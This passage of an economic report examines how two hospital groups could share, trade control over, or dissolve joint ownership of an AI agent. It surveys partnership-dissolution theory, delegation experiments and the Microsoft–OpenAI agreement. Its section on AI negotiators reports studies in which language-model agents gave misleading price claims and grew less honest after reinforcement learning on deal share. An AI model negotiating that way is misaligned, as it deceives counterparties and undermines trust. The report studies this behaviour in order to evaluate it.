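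The bidding game can handle more unequal shares if the larger owner receives a fixed payment before the bidding. This matters if the groups have already traded weight for information. If their shares in a buyout follow their weights, and Northfield has accepted a weight of 0.3 in return for Harbour's results, Northfield would have to pay Harbour $1 million before the bidding. If Harbour's share were 80%, even the fixed payment would not be enough, because Harbour would expect to lose about $33,000 by taking part if it valued the agent at $8 million. The groups could avoid this by agreeing that a change in decision weight does not change their ownership shares.

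### When one group knows what the agent is worth to everyone

So far, nothing Harbour knows would change Northfield's view of the agent. Their values become interdependent if Harbour has secretly tested the agent against the resistant strain.

Northfield would then face the *lemons problem*, named after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the used-car market, where only the seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon"). Suppose Harbour owns the agent and knows its value, while Northfield knows only that the agent is worth between nothing and $10 million to Harbour, with all values equally likely. The agent is always worth 50% more to Northfield, so Northfield should always buy it. But if Northfield offers $6 million, Harbour accepts only if the agent is worth less than that to Harbour. In those cases, the agent is worth an average of $3 million to Harbour and $4.5 million to Northfield, so Northfield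 would overpay on average. The same is true at every other price, so Northfield makes no offer.

#### When each owner knows something

*Partnerships, lemons and efficient trade* (Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu, 1999) extended the analysis to co-owners who each have relevant information. It found that efficient trade is harder than with private values if good news for one owner is also good news for the others, and easier if it is bad news for them. Good news for Harbour would be bad news for the other group if, for example, the agent served remote clinics well at the expense of city hospitals.

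For example, suppose each group has its own estimate of the agent's quality, and the agent's value to that group is its estimate plus a fraction *c* of the other group's. The group that buys the agent learns that the other's estimate was lower, so the agent is worth less than it had hoped, while the group that sells learns that the agent is better than it thought. Both need compensation for these risks. If the estimates are independent and uniform, equal owners can separate efficiently only when *c* is at most 0.5. Above that, no division of shares works. With other distributions, the limit can be much lower. Fieseler and colleagues found that efficient separation can be impossible even if only a very small part of the value is common to all the owners.

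#### When only one owner knows

*Partnership Dissolution with Interdependent Values* (Jehiel and Pauzner, 2004) studies the case closest to Harbour's secret tests, in which one owner is fully informed and the other knows nothing. It finds that in a wide class of situations, no division of shares allows an efficient separation. In many of these, the owners do best if one of them owns everything from the start, the reverse of what Cramton and colleagues found for private values.

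An example based on their linear model shows why. Harbour learns from its tests what the agent is worth to it, which could be anything from nothing to $10 million. Northfield's engineers can repair some of the faults, so the agent's value to Northfield depends less on the test results. That value is $4 million plus 40% of the agent's value to Harbour. Harbour should therefore own the agent if it is worth more than $6.67 million to Harbour, and Northfield should own it otherwise.

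Suppose each group owns half, and either half could be bought for $3.33 million. Harbour would sell when it valued the whole system below $6.67 million and buy when it valued it above that, which is the efficient result. But Northfield would lose either way. It would pay $3.33 million for a half worth $2.67 million to it on average when Harbour sold, and receive $3.33 million for a half worth $3.67 million when Harbour bought.

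Northfield will agree only if the two prices are further apart. Northfield breaks even if Harbour can sell its own half for $2.5 million or buy Northfield's for $3.75 million. At those prices, Harbour does neither if it values the whole agent at between $5 million and $7.5 million, so the agent stays jointly owned. This happens a quarter of the time.

Changing the initial shares affects only who owns the agent when no trade takes place, not that range. In those cases Northfield values the agent slightly more on average than Harbour does, so the best initial split gives Northfield all of it. The table gives the agent's average value to its final owner and the outside subsidy that would make the outcome efficient.

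| Who owns the agent before the tests | Average value after trading | Subsidy needed for efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield | $6.31 million | $0.22 million |
| Half each | $6.28 million | $0.56 million |
| Harbour | $6.25 million | $0.89 million |

An efficient outcome would be worth $6.33 million, so the losses in this example are small. If Northfield's value were $2 million plus 40% of Harbour's, it would be best for Harbour to start with everything.

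The result assumes that half the agent is worth half as much as the whole. It may be worth less if the groups keep blocking each other's decisions. In this example, if half the agent were worth less than about 46% of the whole to each group, both would gain enough from ending the partnership that equal owners could separate efficiently. But if good results raised Northfield's value faster than Harbour's, even a subsidy might not help, because Harbour should own the agent only when the results were bad, which is when it would most like to sell.

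Harbour's secrecy therefore does more damage here than unequal shares. *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, Moldovanu's survey of this research, drew the same contrast: unequal ownership is the main obstacle to a sale when values are private, but differences in information play a major role when values are interdependent.

#### What Harbour can do about its secret results

Before running the tests, Harbour could sell its half to Northfield, with an option to buy the whole agent for $7.5 million if the results are good enough. Alternatively, the groups could keep equal shares and let Harbour set both a buying and a selling price in advance. Jehiel and Pauzner point out that the informed owner would then choose the best prices of its own accord, because the other owner will accept only terms on which it breaks even.

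An early sale can be unwise with private values, because it creates a sole owner who may later be unable to resell efficiently. Cramton and colleagues made this argument about the US Federal Communications Commission's plan to give away mobile-telephone licences by lottery. They thought the applicants would do better to enter as one group, own the licence in equal shares and then play the bidding game.

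If Harbour has already run its tests, it would do best to show Northfield the records before they discuss a price. If it can't show them, it could accept part of the price later, as a royalty tied to the agent's performance. Jehiel and Pauzner expected that delayed payments might help, but warned that they would help little if later performance were poor evidence of what the informed owner had known.

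### Buy-sell clauses and auctions

Many partnership contracts include a *buy-sell clause*, or Texas shootout, in which one owner names a price and the other must either buy or sell at that price. De Frutos and Kittsteiner (2004), in *Efficient partnership dissolution under buy/sell clauses*, describe how two British cable companies used one to decide who would own their joint venture, Cable London. In August 1999, NTL named a price of about £428 million for a half share, and Telewest chose to buy.

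Lawyers recommend these clauses because an owner who might have to either buy or sell has a reason to name a fair price. But the price is fair only if the owner thinks buying and selling are equally likely. If Northfield values the agent at $8 million, it will probably be the buyer, so it names a lower price. With uniform private values, its best price for the whole agent is half of its own value plus $2.5 million, or $6.5 million. If Harbour values the agent at $7 million, it buys Northfield's half based on the $6.5 million price, although Northfield values the agent more.

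The groups would have avoided this mistake if Harbour had named the price, because it would have said $6 million and Northfield would have bought. The owner with the lower value should name the price when both values are above the middle of the range, and the owner with the higher value should name it when both are below. But nobody knows in advance which case applies.

The group that values the agent less ends up with it one time in eight, but usually when the two values are close, so the clause still achieves 94% of the possible gain. It does less well at dividing that gain. On average, the group that names the price ends up with $2.71 million and the group that chooses ends up with $3.85 million, whereas each would expect $3.33 million in an auction.

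#### Bidding for the right to choose

De Frutos and Kittsteiner found that the clause becomes efficient if the owners first bid for the right to choose. The higher bidder becomes the chooser and pays the other owner the lower of the two bids. Suppose the values are again $8 million for Northfield and $7 million for Harbour.

1. Northfield bids $917,000 and Harbour bids $750,000.
2. Northfield pays Harbour $750,000 and becomes the chooser.
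3. Harbour names its true value of $7 million for the whole agent.
4. Northfield buys Harbour's half for $3.5 million.

Owners with extreme values gain the most from choosing, so they bid the most. An owner that valued the agent at $3 million would have bid the same as Harbour. From losing, Harbour learns that Northfield values the agent at either more than $7 million or less than $3 million, and that the two are equally likely. Harbour is therefore as likely to buy as to sell, so it has no reason to distort the price and names its true value. This result depends on both owners' values coming from the same distribution.

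Owners may also try to find out how much their co-owners value the system before the shootout clause takes effect. *Partnership Dissolution* compares a shootout with an auction when one owner has some chance of learning the other's valuation. The shootout becomes more efficient as that chance rises. The auction is efficient when the owner is certain to learn it or certain not to, but not in between. A group worried about leaks from its own staff might therefore prefer the shootout clause.

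Owners may also name an honest price when they face uncertainty they can't express as probabilities. Bauch and Riedel (2024), in *The Texas shoot-out under Knightian uncertainty*, found that a cautious owner in this position names its true value if that value lies in a middle range. Both owners would still rather choose whether to buy or sell than name the price, and both would prefer not to use the clause at all.

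#### Who should name the price

Now suppose the agent is worth the same to both groups, but only Harbour knows how much. If Northfield has to name the price, its best guess is $5 million. Harbour buys when the agent is worth more than that and sells when it is worth less, gaining an average of $1.25 million at Northfield's expense.

If Harbour names the price, Northfield can protect itself by tossing a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. It then receives half the agent's true value on average, whatever the price. The better-informed owner should therefore name the price.

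Harbour won't volunteer to name a price, because doing so would give up the advantage of knowing more. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2010) observes that owners rarely trigger these clauses in practice. In its model, owners prefer to make simple offers to buy or sell, and negotiations can fail. *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) found, both in theory and in experiments, that leaving open who names the price leads to unequal and inefficient outcomes. Northfield should ask for a clause that lets it require Harbour to name a price.

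An outside valuation may be a poor substitute. In a proposal for how courts should resolve business deadlocks, Landeo and Spier (2013) argue that the owners of a closely held business may know its value better than anyone could work out from its accounts. An agent that depends on Harbour's data and its staff's habits would raise the same difficulty.

### Owners who are short of cash

These procedures assume that whoever should own the agent can pay for it. Cramton and colleagues assume that every owner has enough money to cover any payment the procedure might require, which could be as much as $5 million in the two-owner bidding game.

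A buy-sell clause can force a co-owner who is short of cash to sell its share for less than it thinks the share is worth. Suppose Harbour values the agent at $8 million but can raise only $2 million, and Northfield, which values it at $5 million, knows this. Northfield offers slightly more than $2 million for a half share. Harbour can't raise enough to buy at that price, so it must sell its half, which it values at $4 million. Northfield then owns the whole agent, even though Harbour values it more.

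The contract could give the chooser time to borrow, or let either side pay in instalments. A buyer could pay partly in kind, for example by letting the seller use the agent free for several years. Paying royalties would reduce the cash needed at the start and help with the lemons problem, but the amount the seller received would depend on how well the buyer ran the agent.

### Which ownership shares to start with

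Owners who expect to separate can choose their initial shares with that in mind. In *Optimal structure and dissolution of partnerships*, Loertscher and Wasser (2019) looked for the shares that work best when the dissolution procedure must create value for the owners and may also have to raise money, for instance to cover legal costs. If the owners' private information comes from the same distribution, equal shares are always among the best, even when the owners' values are interdependent.

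For each owner, they find the value at which that owner gains least from separating. If that value is higher for Northfield than for Harbour, moving a little ownership from Northfield to Harbour makes Northfield easier to satisfy, which outweighs the added difficulty of satisfying Harbour. Ownership shares are best when no such move helps.

When one owner is likely to value the agent more and only efficiency matters, that owner should usually start with the larger share. If raising money matters enough, it can be better for this likely buyer to start with no share. Loertscher and Wasser compare this second case to start-ups whose founders plan from the outset to sell to a company such as Google.

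In data cited by De Frutos and Kittsteiner, about two thirds of two-partner joint ventures announced between 1985 and 2000 had equal shares. Of 193 equal-share ventures in the United States, 51 ended with one partner buying out the other, and 90 had no change in ownership.

Equal shares are a sensible start for Northfield and Harbour if each will privately learn how useful the agent is to it. If only Harbour will run tests, and the results matter to both groups, it may be better for one of them to own the agent outright before the tests begin.

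### When staying together may be best

Co-owners in a dispute should sometimes stay together. Fershtman and Szabadi (2020), in *Efficient Resolution of Partnership Disputes*, studied owners who each contribute to the business. In their main example, the business is worth the sum of the two owners' separate values, minus the cost of their dispute. Suppose the agent would be worth $6 million to Northfield alone and $5 million to Harbour alone. If the dispute costs $3 million, the agent is worth $8 million under joint ownership, so they should continue to own it together. If the dispute costs $7 million, joint ownership is worth only $4 million, so Northfield should buy Harbour out.

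Only the groups know their own values, so an arbitrator has to get them to report those values honestly. This is harder when the dispute is mild. With equal shares and uniform values, an arbitrator without outside money can guarantee the right decision only if the dispute costs either nothing or at least about $3.47 million.

The arbitrator has to reward honest reports, and can recover the money by charging each group a fee to take part. If the dispute costs $2 million, the rewards average $813,000, but the groups will pay only $400,000 in fees because they find their current situation fairly tolerable. If it costs $5 million, the rewards rise to $1.46 million, but the groups will pay $2.5 million to escape the dispute. For minor disagreements, the groups may have to accept an arbitrator who sometimes decides wrongly, or jointly fund a subsidy before either learns its own value.

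### Copying, licensing and splitting an AI system

Fershtman and Szabadi restrict their model to assets that only one party can keep, such as a restaurant's location or an exclusive right to a technology. They contrast these with a medical practice shared by two physicians, who can separate and each open their own. An AI agent may be closer to the medical practice, because each group could leave with a copy.

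Suppose again that sole ownership is worth $8 million to Northfield and $4 million to Harbour. If copies don't interfere with each other, two copies are worth $12 million, and a buyout that leaves Harbour without a copy wastes $4 million. If the groups compete, each copy may be worth less, but copying is still better than a buyout as long as each copy keeps more than two thirds of its standalone value. The groups would also have to count the cost of running two systems, and Northfield's copy might soon become outdated without Harbour's laboratory data.

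Harbour could instead sell its ownership and keep a licence to use the agent. The price would then cover only the right to retrain the agent, share it with others or shut it down. The groups could also split the agent by use. Suppose the antibiotic orders are worth $1 million to Northfield and $5 million to Harbour, and the surgical orders are worth $5 million to Northfield and $2 million to Harbour. The agent is then worth $7 million if Harbour buys all of it, but $10 million if each group takes the use it values more.

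Each group then has private information about several uses and how well they work together, which it can no longer express in a single bid. Figueroa and Skreta (2026) take a first step toward modeling this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, where two parties negotiate over two assets and each has three pieces of private information.

Most of these models also assume that the loser doesn't care what the winner does with the asset. But Northfield's patients would suffer if Harbour used the agent after the sale to buy up the region's antibiotics. Northfield should therefore ask for more than its share is worth, or keep a veto over the decisions that could harm it. If the co-owners were two nations, there might be no affordable price that made up for the danger of leaving a powerful system under the other's sole control. They wouldn't have to choose a single owner if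 they copied the system, but copying it could start the race that Critch hoped shared ownership would prevent.

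## Testing the design against experiments with people and AI agents

In the examples so far, Northfield hands over a decision as soon as the price covers the harm it expects. In laboratory experiments, many people keep control even when they would earn more by giving it up.

### Keeping control at a cost

In *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013), pairs of people played a card game in which one player, the manager, could give the other, the worker, the right to decide.

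1. The manager starts with the right to choose one of 36 cards, and either keeps that right or gives it to the worker.
2. One card lies face up and pays each player 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one pays the manager 40 points, another pays the worker 40, and 33 pay nothing.
3. Each player can spend points on a chance of seeing every card.
4. The player without the right recommends a card, and the player with the right chooses.

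The four versions of the game differed in what each player earned from the other's favourite card. The manager should delegate if the worker's favourite pays the manager 35 points, because a worker who gets to choose will search harder, but should keep the right to choose if it pays only 20.

| Worker's favourite pays manager | Manager's favourite pays worker | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Manager's average points, keeping / delegating |
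|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | Never | 16% | 18.3 / 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | Never | 14% | 19.0 / 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | Always | 36% | 19.1 / 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Always | 43% | 18.4 / 26.6 |

The study had 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich, including those in extra control sessions. In each main session, participants played ten rounds with changing partners and earned about $35 in an hour. Managers rarely delegated when they shouldn't have, but they failed to delegate in about 60% of the cases where they should have. In the last version, workers also earned more when they had the right to choose, so the managers' reluctance to delegate lowered both sides' earnings.

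Managers who kept control did not do so because they expected workers to be lazy. Fehr and colleagues asked managers how hard they expected workers to search. By those estimates, managers who kept control would have earned more by delegating in 68% of cases in the third version and 92% in the fourth. Practice helped only a little. In a 50-round version with 64 people, managers delegated 56.5% of the time in the second half.

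Managers seem to have disliked being overruled. Some managers who had delegated found the best card and recommended it, but the worker chose a different one. These managers earned the same as if they had never found the card, but they were less likely to delegate in the next round. Managers also delegated more in a control version where they never saw the cards and so could not be overruled, even though delegation was less profitable there. Northfield has no test results of its own, so it may find the antibiotic order easier to give up than a decision on which both groups have forecasts.

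Losing control also discouraged people from searching. Between 30% and 50% of the players without the right to choose didn't search at all, even though a little searching cost almost nothing. If Northfield hands over the antibiotic order, its staff may stop collecting the admissions data the agent still needs. The agreement should therefore require Northfield to keep supplying that data.

### What control is worth in itself

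Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the value of a decision right from the value of its results by comparing two answers from the same person. Suppose Northfield's director is indifferent between keeping the antibiotic decision and handing it over for a fee. The researchers then describe the possible results of each choice as a lottery, with no decision attached. If the director values the lottery from handing the decision over at $20,000 more than the lottery from keeping it, keeping the decision must be worth $20,000 to the director for its own sake.

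*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) found that people in France and Japan also placed a significant value on control. The study tested three motives: independence from other people's decisions, power over others, and self-reliance (the wish to carry out one's own decision). Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. If this applies to co-owners, they may object less to a change in weight than to losing a decision they make alone, because a shared agent already carries out a compromise instead of any one owner's decision.

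It is unclear how far these results apply to companies and states, since the participants were individuals deciding for themselves over small sums. A company's board can compare the figures and replace an executive who turns down a profitable deal. But an executive may enjoy keeping control while the shareholders bear the cost. Fehr and colleagues expected that people inside firms might resist giving up decision rights even when doing so would benefit them financially, and that politicians might hold on to power for too long.

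A state may also have good reason to refuse the trade. If it can't recover control of a powerful system, caution and attachment to control would both lead it to refuse. The two-lottery comparison could help a designer tell these motives apart, but only if officials answered honestly, and they would have a reason to exaggerate if their answers affected the price.

### Relying on advice instead

People may also keep a decision because they expect honest advice. *Authority and communication in the laboratory* (Lai and Lim, 2012) gave an uninformed manager the choice to delegate to an informed worker or to keep the decision and listen to the worker's cheap talk. In one game, delegating was worse for the manager than deciding with useless advice. Managers almost always kept the decision, and workers told the truth.

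In the other game, theory predicted that advice would be useless and that managers should delegate. Managers delegated more often than not, but some kept the decision, and some workers gave them useful information. Lai and Lim explain this with a *level-k* model, in which people expect others to think fewer steps ahead than they do. A manager who thinks a worker isn't fully strategic will expect some honest advice, and managers in this experiment were right to expect it. This explanation doesn't fit the card game, where the managers' own expectations favoured delegation.

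In both studies, managers could delegate only the whole decision. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), managers could also limit the worker's options. The 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam earned about €20 to €26 on average in two-hour sessions.

The manager and worker had to choose one of three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, project A gave the manager 120 points and the worker 10, project C gave the manager 10 and the worker 120, and project B gave each of them 80. The table shows how many options managers allowed when they had to delegate, and how often they kept the decision when they could choose.

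| Chance of a conflict | Worker may choose any project | Two projects | One project | Manager keeps the decision if free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66% | 29% | 5% | 63% |
| 40% | 14% | 64% | 23% | 65% |
| 60% | 13% | 45% | 42% | 71% |

The best number of options to allow was three in the first row, two in the second and one in the third. As theory predicts, managers allowed fewer options as conflict became more likely, but in the last row more than half still allowed the worker too many.

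Workers usually told the truth when interests matched. When interests conflicted, they admitted it or gave no information in only 2% to 12% of cases. At a 60% chance of conflict, the link between the situation and the message measured 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the standard prediction was that messages would reveal nothing.

Managers nevertheless failed to profit from this extra honesty. When the chance of conflict was 60%, they earned less by taking advice or delegating than the average of 82.7 points they would have earned by ignoring the worker and always choosing project A. Northfield should therefore compare any arrangement that relies on Harbour's unverified reports with a fixed order that ignores them.

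Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof found no sign that attachment to control explained which managers kept the decision. Managers' answers to questions about control and power did not predict whether they delegated, but their earlier earnings did. Those who had earned more from delegating tended to delegate again.

Managers delegated much more often when they could set limits on the worker. At a 60% chance of conflict, they delegated 29% of the time with that option and 6% without it. Northfield may likewise agree to let Harbour order up to 16,000 courses after refusing to let it order without a limit.

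People can underuse information even when it is honest. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019), in *Communication and behavior in organizations*, studied managers who had to coordinate their divisions while meeting each division's local needs, which only its own manager knew. Communication was close to the best that theory allowed, but decisions responded too little to the divisions' needs. A shared agent could avoid this mistake by following an agreed formula, provided the owners couldn't override the result whenever they disliked it.

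### Ending a partnership

In theory, a buy-sell clause sometimes gives the asset to the owner who values it less, while a suitable auction doesn't. *Partnership dissolution mechanisms in the laboratory* (Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal, 2012) compared the two and found that the clause performed slightly better. Many participants named their true value instead of misstating it to gain an advantage, especially under the clause.

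This result is reassuring only if owners use the clause. Brooks and colleagues ran an experiment in which using it was optional. The 116 participants, students at the University of Alberta, earned an average of $17 plus a $5 fee over 16 rounds. In each round, two partners owned equal halves of a business worth 150 or 400 tokens, with the lower value three times as likely. The business was worth 100 tokens more if one partner owned all of it.

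One partner named a price and made a single offer to buy, to sell, or to do either (a buy-sell offer). The partners gained the extra 100 only if the offer led to a sale, and a buy-sell offer always did. Theory predicted that nobody would make a buy-sell offer, because the partner making the offer could get more of the gain by offering only to buy or only to sell.

| Who knew the value | Buy-sell offers, low / high value | Failed separations, low / high value | Failures predicted, low / high value |
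|---|---|---|---|
| Both partners | 6% / 9% | 14% / 16% | 0% / 0% |
| Only the partner receiving the offer | 16% overall | 24% / 51% | 0% / 100% |
| Only the partner making the offer | 38% / 28% | 26% / 39% | 0% / 0% |

Participants made more buy-sell offers than theory predicted, but still preferred simple offers. Some separations failed even when both partners knew the value, probably because people turned down offers that seemed unfair. When an uninformed partner made the offer and the value was high, fewer separations failed than predicted. The informed partners rejected 97% of simple offers to buy, so almost all sales came from offers to sell and buy-sell offers.

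Brooks and colleagues also cite a survey of real-estate investment companies. All 33 respondents used buy-sell clauses, and 82% said they rarely or never triggered them, although the survey doesn't show how often they had reason to. In another of their examples, the brewer Carlsberg wanted full control of its Russian joint venture with Scottish & Newcastle. The partners had a buy-sell clause, but Carlsberg joined Heineken in a bid for Scottish & Newcastle itself. Scottish & Newcastle began legal action and accepted the bid only after months of negotiation.

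In these experiments, the asset's value was either known or had known odds. *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership* instead tested an asset whose value depended on a draw from an urn of unknown composition. Each participant tried free bargaining, a buy-sell clause and an auction. The auction was the most efficient, and free bargaining ended in disagreement surprisingly often. Co-owners who can't estimate the odds of what their AI system will be worth should therefore agree on an auction in advance rather than plan to negotiate a price later.

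### AI agents as negotiators

The hospital groups might let AI agents negotiate for them. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. Each seller had a minimum price and each buyer a maximum, set so that a deal was always possible. Both sides sent a message and a price in each round, for up to six rounds. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

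The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. Each played against itself 80 times under each of four conditions: both sides knew the other's limit, only the buyer did, only the seller did, or neither did. When only one agent knew the other's limit, the uninformed agent took on average between 58% and 70% of the gain from trade, whereas standard bargaining models predict that the informed agent will take most of it.

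The informed agents were also dishonest. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully open), with 1 meaning misleading but technically true, and they averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could accept $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents were slightly trusting, but the informed ones still did not get a better deal. Another judge model gave different scores but ranked the experiments in almost the same order.

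The uninformed agents did well because they made bolder opening offers. In about two thirds of trials, they opened with a price beyond the other side's limit, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew the limits. The informed agents made milder opening offers than they did under full information and made larger concessions. Removing the messages roughly halved the uninformed buyers' advantage with GPT-5.2 but had little effect on the uninformed sellers' advantage. Much of the effect therefore came from the prices.

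Other experiments suggest that AI agents make poor use of what they know about each other. In the trading study by Erdogan and colleagues, exact knowledge of the other side's values helped one model and hurt another. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cosentino and colleagues in which language models formed accurate pictures of their counterparts but failed to use them to gain concessions.

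#### Training made the agents stronger and less honest

This weakness may not last. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for results. The reward was the agent's share of the gain, with no separate reward for lying.

When the buyer knew the seller's limit, training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the available gain, and the buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35. When the seller knew the buyer's limit, training the seller raised the average price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and the seller's honesty score fell by up to 0.72. Under one of the methods, the average price was above the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyer traded at a loss.

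When the same model learned to play both roles against itself, the split favoured the seller and fewer deals closed, which reduced the total gain by up to 14% of what was available. Removing the messages eliminated almost all of the trained buyer's advantage. The trained seller still got high prices without messages, but it closed deals in only 2.5% of trials, down from 63%.

The untrained Qwen3-8B hadn't shown the advantage from ignorance that the other five models did, so newer or differently trained agents may not show it either. The test also involved private values, meaning that a seller's minimum price doesn't change what rice is worth to the buyer. Harbour's forecast, however, does change which order is best for Northfield. The results are therefore better evidence of how AI agents would haggle over weight than of whether they would honestly report a forecast for the coming winter.

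### Adjusting the hospital groups' terms

A designer should first allow for owners who value control for its own sake. At a bias of 4,000 courses, Northfield needs at least $77,000 to give up the antibiotic decision, and Harbour, before running its tests, would pay up to $243,000 for it. So the sale can still go ahead if Northfield values control itself at up to $166,000.

A trade in weight leaves less room for agreement. When disclosure costs Harbour 5 units of harm, the groups can agree on any weight for Northfield between 0.29 and 0.43. If Northfield counts the loss of control as 2 further units of harm, its minimum rises to 0.39. At about 2.9 units, no weight satisfies both groups. More weight can't compensate Northfield, because Harbour needs that weight in return for disclosure, so the premium should be money or control over another decision.

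The groups should start with limited delegation, which people accept more readily, and let Northfield keep sole control of some decisions. The experiments also support a clause that lets Northfield require Harbour to name a buy-sell price, since even informed owners usually avoided naming one.

If AI agents negotiate for the groups, the groups should test the agents for honesty after any training that rewards better deals. As with a veto, a separate program could enforce the groups' limits. For example, it could reject any agreement that puts Northfield's weight below its minimum, however persuasive Harbour's negotiator is.

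## Checking the design against existing AI partnerships and the law

The laboratory experiments involved small sums and short games, whereas companies have bargained over control and information together in AI deals worth billions of dollars. No owner in the deals below made the trade Critch proposed, which is to give up weight in a shared agent's objective in return for a disclosure, but the contracts include some of the same steps.

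### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has funded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, since 2019. In return for money and computing power, it received the right to use and sell OpenAI's technology, but not control of the company, which a nonprofit foundation oversees. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board for a few months but gave up the seat in July 2024.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause in the companies' agreement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems "that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

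#### Who could declare AGI

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. This reportedly caused tension because Microsoft feared a premature declaration (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI knew more about its models than Microsoft did and would have gained from declaring AGI. Northfield would be in Microsoft's position if Harbour could increase its own weight by announcing that its forecasts were good enough.

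The companies had tried to make the test more concrete. Willison cites a December 2024 news report that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Profits are easier to verify than general intelligence, but they are poor evidence of what a model can do. The reported test also concerned the ability to earn those profits, so the companies could still disagree about whether it had been met.

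OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft in October 2025. Microsoft supported OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social mission, and held about 27% of the new corporation. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced a further amendment in April 2026.

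| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Revenue OpenAI shares with Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 at the same percentage, with a cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |
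| Revenue Microsoft shares with OpenAI | Not mentioned | None |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Access for other companies' software only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, until AGI, with some exceptions | Any cloud service, but normally on Azure first |

The April terms appear to be the ones in force in late 2026. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. This is clearly true of the revenue share, but less clear for research methods, because the April announcement does not mention them and neither company has published the whole contract. If the October terms still cover research methods, a panel's verdict on AGI could end Microsoft's access to them before 2030.

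Replacing the AGI test with a date and a cap removed a large incentive for OpenAI to claim it had built AGI. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), so it would owe $10 billion on revenue of $50 billion. Under the October terms, it could have ended the arrangement by persuading the panel that it had built AGI. Determining when the payments end no longer requires judging a model's intelligence. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion in revenue at the 20% rate.

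Northfield and Harbour should tie a transfer of weight to a date or a count where that will do, and appoint a neutral judge if the transfer has to depend on something only Harbour can assess. The Microsoft agreement doesn't show how well a judge would work, since the companies dropped the AGI test for payments six months after announcing the panel.

#### What Microsoft could see

The October agreement also separated research from other information. It defined research as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, and included models meant only for internal use. Research did not include model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), model architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models, so the earlier cut-off for Microsoft's research rights did not apply to those. Harbour could similarly give the agent its forecasts for many years but its laboratory methods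 for only a few.

Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models had to stay within limits on computing power. This kind of limit is easier to check than a promise not to learn from a partner's secrets, since large training runs need a lot of hardware. OpenAI described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so the limit was also generous.

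#### Where the partnership strained

The sharpest disagreement in 2026 was about exclusivity. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use many of Amazon's chips. Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. Two months after OpenAI announced the Amazon partnership, the amended agreement let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud service.

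Microsoft was also improving its own fallback. It invested in OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Mistral and released seven models of its own in June 2026, according to 陆 (2026) in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The same report puts Microsoft's revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI at $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, perhaps 70% of its AI revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that the figure for the following quarter was $10 billion, or about 11% of all Microsoft's revenue.

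OpenAI and Microsoft depend on each other. In a document for investors, OpenAI listed its ties to Microsoft as a risk because Microsoft provides "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. Both companies had a lot to lose, which gave them reason to renegotiate instead of ending the relationship. Two hospital groups that could replace their agent within a month would have less reason to renegotiate.

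The partnership supports using fixed dates, separate levels of access and repeated renegotiation, but it leaves the central step untested. Microsoft gave mostly money and computing power in exchange for information, and there is no sign that the companies ever put a price on a share of control over what a model does.

### Data collectives with voting rights

Some groups give people votes in return for their data. Vana is a network on which people pool their data to train AI models. Winn explains in *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models* that developers propose a model, and people who contribute data receive ownership in proportion to how much their data helped. Each pool belongs to a *data DAO*, or decentralized autonomous organization, whose members vote using tokens recorded on a blockchain.

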